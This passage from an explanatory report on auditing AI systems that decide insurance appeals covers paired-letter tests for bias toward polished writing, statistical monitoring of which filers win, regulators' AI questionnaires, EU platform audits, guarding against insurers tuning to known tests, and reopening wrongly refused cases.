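3. Have people check that both versions state the same facts.
4. Send both through the normal intake under test identities, in random order, and block any payment or notice to a patient.
5. As a control, send an unchanged copy of each original letter through twice.
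6. Count how many decisions changed, and in which direction.

Suppose an audit tests 400 pairs of letters, each with a plain version and a more polished one. Only the polished version wins in 30 pairs and only the plain one wins in 10, so the decision changes in 40 pairs, or 10%. If it also changes in 12 of 400 pairs of identical letters, or 3%, polish accounts for about 7 percentage points beyond the system's ordinary inconsistency. The net advantage of polish is (30 − 10) / 400, or 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

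An insurer should report both numbers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net advantage.

Outsiders can't easily run these tests. Filing appeals for invented patients could be fraud, so a live test needs the insurer's cooperation or a regulator's authority. A patients' group could ask real patients to take part, but each has only one appeal to file. The group would have to compare two sets of patients, which takes far more cases, and give half of them a letter it expected to do worse.

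### Watching who wins

Outcome monitoring means checking for a drafting tool or representative that wins unusually often. It is a rough real-world version of Suttle and Lillis's persuadability measure, without their control over who argues which case. A service may win often because its letters sway the AI, because it turns away weak cases, or because it is good at finding missing records.

The insurer can first estimate how many appeals a service should win. If a service files 200 appeals, and appeals with similar treatments and evidence succeed 40% of the time, it should win about 80. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 7. If the service wins 104 appeals, it is about three and a half standard deviations above the expected number, which is very unlikely to be luck.

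An insurer that monitors many services needs a high threshold for flagging them. With 50 services and a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would flag about one service at each check. A threshold of three standard deviations would almost eliminate these false alarms, but real effects would take longer to detect.

A flag should lead to a check of the cases, not a penalty. Experts can decide the 104 successful appeals again from the medical records, without the letters. If they would grant about 100, the service probably chooses its clients well or collects better evidence. If they would grant only 80, the service's writing style is leading the AI to grant appeals it should deny, and the insurer should fix the AI.

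It may be hard to tell which tool wrote a letter. Representatives usually have to identify themselves, but patients who use a chatbot at home don't, and few filers comply with requirements to label authorship. An insurer could group letters by similar wording, though two tools built on the same model may produce similar letters.

Auditors can apply the same method to the companies that make decisions. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews requests for several insurers, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals when patients appealed. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests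 for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. NaviHealth may have received weaker requests than the others, so these figures justify examining its files but don't prove that it made bad decisions.

### What regulators check now

American insurance regulators are developing a common set of questions about AI, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states have been testing it since March 2026, some in formal examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. It is neither a certification nor a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The regulators planned to consider a final version at their autumn meeting. California, one of the 12, has also asked insurers for information about their AI use and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*,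 2026).

The August draft has four parts, covering how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, its high-risk models and their data. For each high-risk model, the insurer gives the version number, a description of its testing and the date of the last test. The insurer also explains how it finds and resolves errors, and says whether it cut staff when it introduced the AI. After feedback from the pilot, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* added a request for a list of all models and asked insurers to cite the document and page that support their answers on governance.

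These questions should identify insurers that have never tested their AI. They are much weaker as an audit of decisions, because insurers describe their own tests and set their own criteria for high-risk uses. The draft includes no request for a random sample of decisions or for paired tests, although examiners can request claim files under their existing powers. The answers are confidential, so patients won't learn how their insurer did.

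Regulators can still use bulk data to change the rules. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers to submit detailed figures on prior authorization for each type of service. According to KFF, it then banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including some with many requests and high approval rates, such as physical therapy. If an insurer approves nearly every request for a service, dropping the check eliminates both the paperwork and the wrongful denials.

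In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or explain why it won't follow a recommendation. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. But the audits test compliance with the Act, so a platform can pass with a lawful complaints procedure that still favours well-written appeals.

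Public agencies may not be set up to audit continuously. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Oversight usually began when something changed, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and generally didn't continue after approval. Only one official reported an AI oversight body with formal authority. Six people can't represent a whole public sector, but this kind of oversight is a poor fit for AI adjudicators. They can become less accurate as filers learn what works, even if the agency changes nothing.

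### Access, secrecy and reopened cases

Auditors depend on the organisations they audit for evidence. Many insurers lack robust processes for monitoring their AI tools' accuracy, according to Stanford Health Policy, so an auditor who asks for test results may find there are none. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers most consistently answered questions about oversight by saying a human was in the loop, but that he had seen little documentation. In comments published by NAIC, the insurance industry asked for participation in the American pilot to be voluntary. That may be reasonable for a trial, but if a permanent audit were voluntary, the insurers with the most to hide would stay out of it.

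Independent access would solve much of this problem. A regulator with the full log of decisions could draw its own sample and check the log against the notices patients received. If an insurer sent 52,000 notices and the log lists 51,200 decisions, 800 decisions are missing from the log. The inspector general recommended that the federal Medicare agency regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. The agency didn't explicitly accept or reject the related recommendations on nursing-facility refusals. Insurers can now report that they reversed 0% of appealed refusals without saying whether they received any appeals. KFF reports that a proposed federal rule would require counts as well as percentages, but not a breakdown by service.

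Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the audited platform chooses and pays its auditor, though the Act bars fees that depend on the result. Researchers approved by a national regulator provide a second check, because they can request internal data from the largest platforms. Regulators still have to enforce researchers' access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

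An insurer that knows the test cases can also prepare for them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An insurer could defeat its test without cheating so deliberately. If its engineers adjust the AI until it passes the same 400 pairs every quarter, the AI may learn those pairs and still favour polished letters from real patients.

The auditor can make this harder by writing new pairs from recent cases, keeping them secret and sending them through the normal intake at irregular times. But if every pair changes, a better score may only mean that the new pairs were easier. Reusing a quarter of the pairs, still in secret, would make the results comparable over time. The auditor could publish the rest after use so that outsiders can check whether the tests were fair.

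An audit in June is too late for a patient who needed a scan in March. Continuous sampling shortens the delay. If experts check eight random decisions a week, they see 32 in four weeks, and the insurer could investigate whenever eight or more of those are wrong. With a normal error rate of 10%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about 1% of the time. If the rate had jumped to 30%, the insurer would detect it about 79% of the time. A rise from 10% to 13% would take far longer to detect.

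The insurer should also reopen past cases. Suppose an audit finds that a model version introduced in September misread clinic notes that counted physiotherapy in sessions instead of weeks. With good records, the insurer can find every case that version refused for too little physiotherapy, decide it again and write to the patient without waiting for an appeal. It should reimburse patients who paid for their own scans. Patients still need a fast appeal, because an audit can't make up for a diagnosis that came three months late.

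Wrongful grants should be handled differently. A patient who answered honestly and got a scan because the AI rated her letter highly has done nothing wrong, and having to repay the money could ruin her. Unless there was fraud, the insurer should bear the cost and correct the system for future cases. In procurement, it may be impossible to reopen a decision once the winning firm has started construction. The losing bidder may be able to claim damages, but the buyer will usually have to keep the contract.
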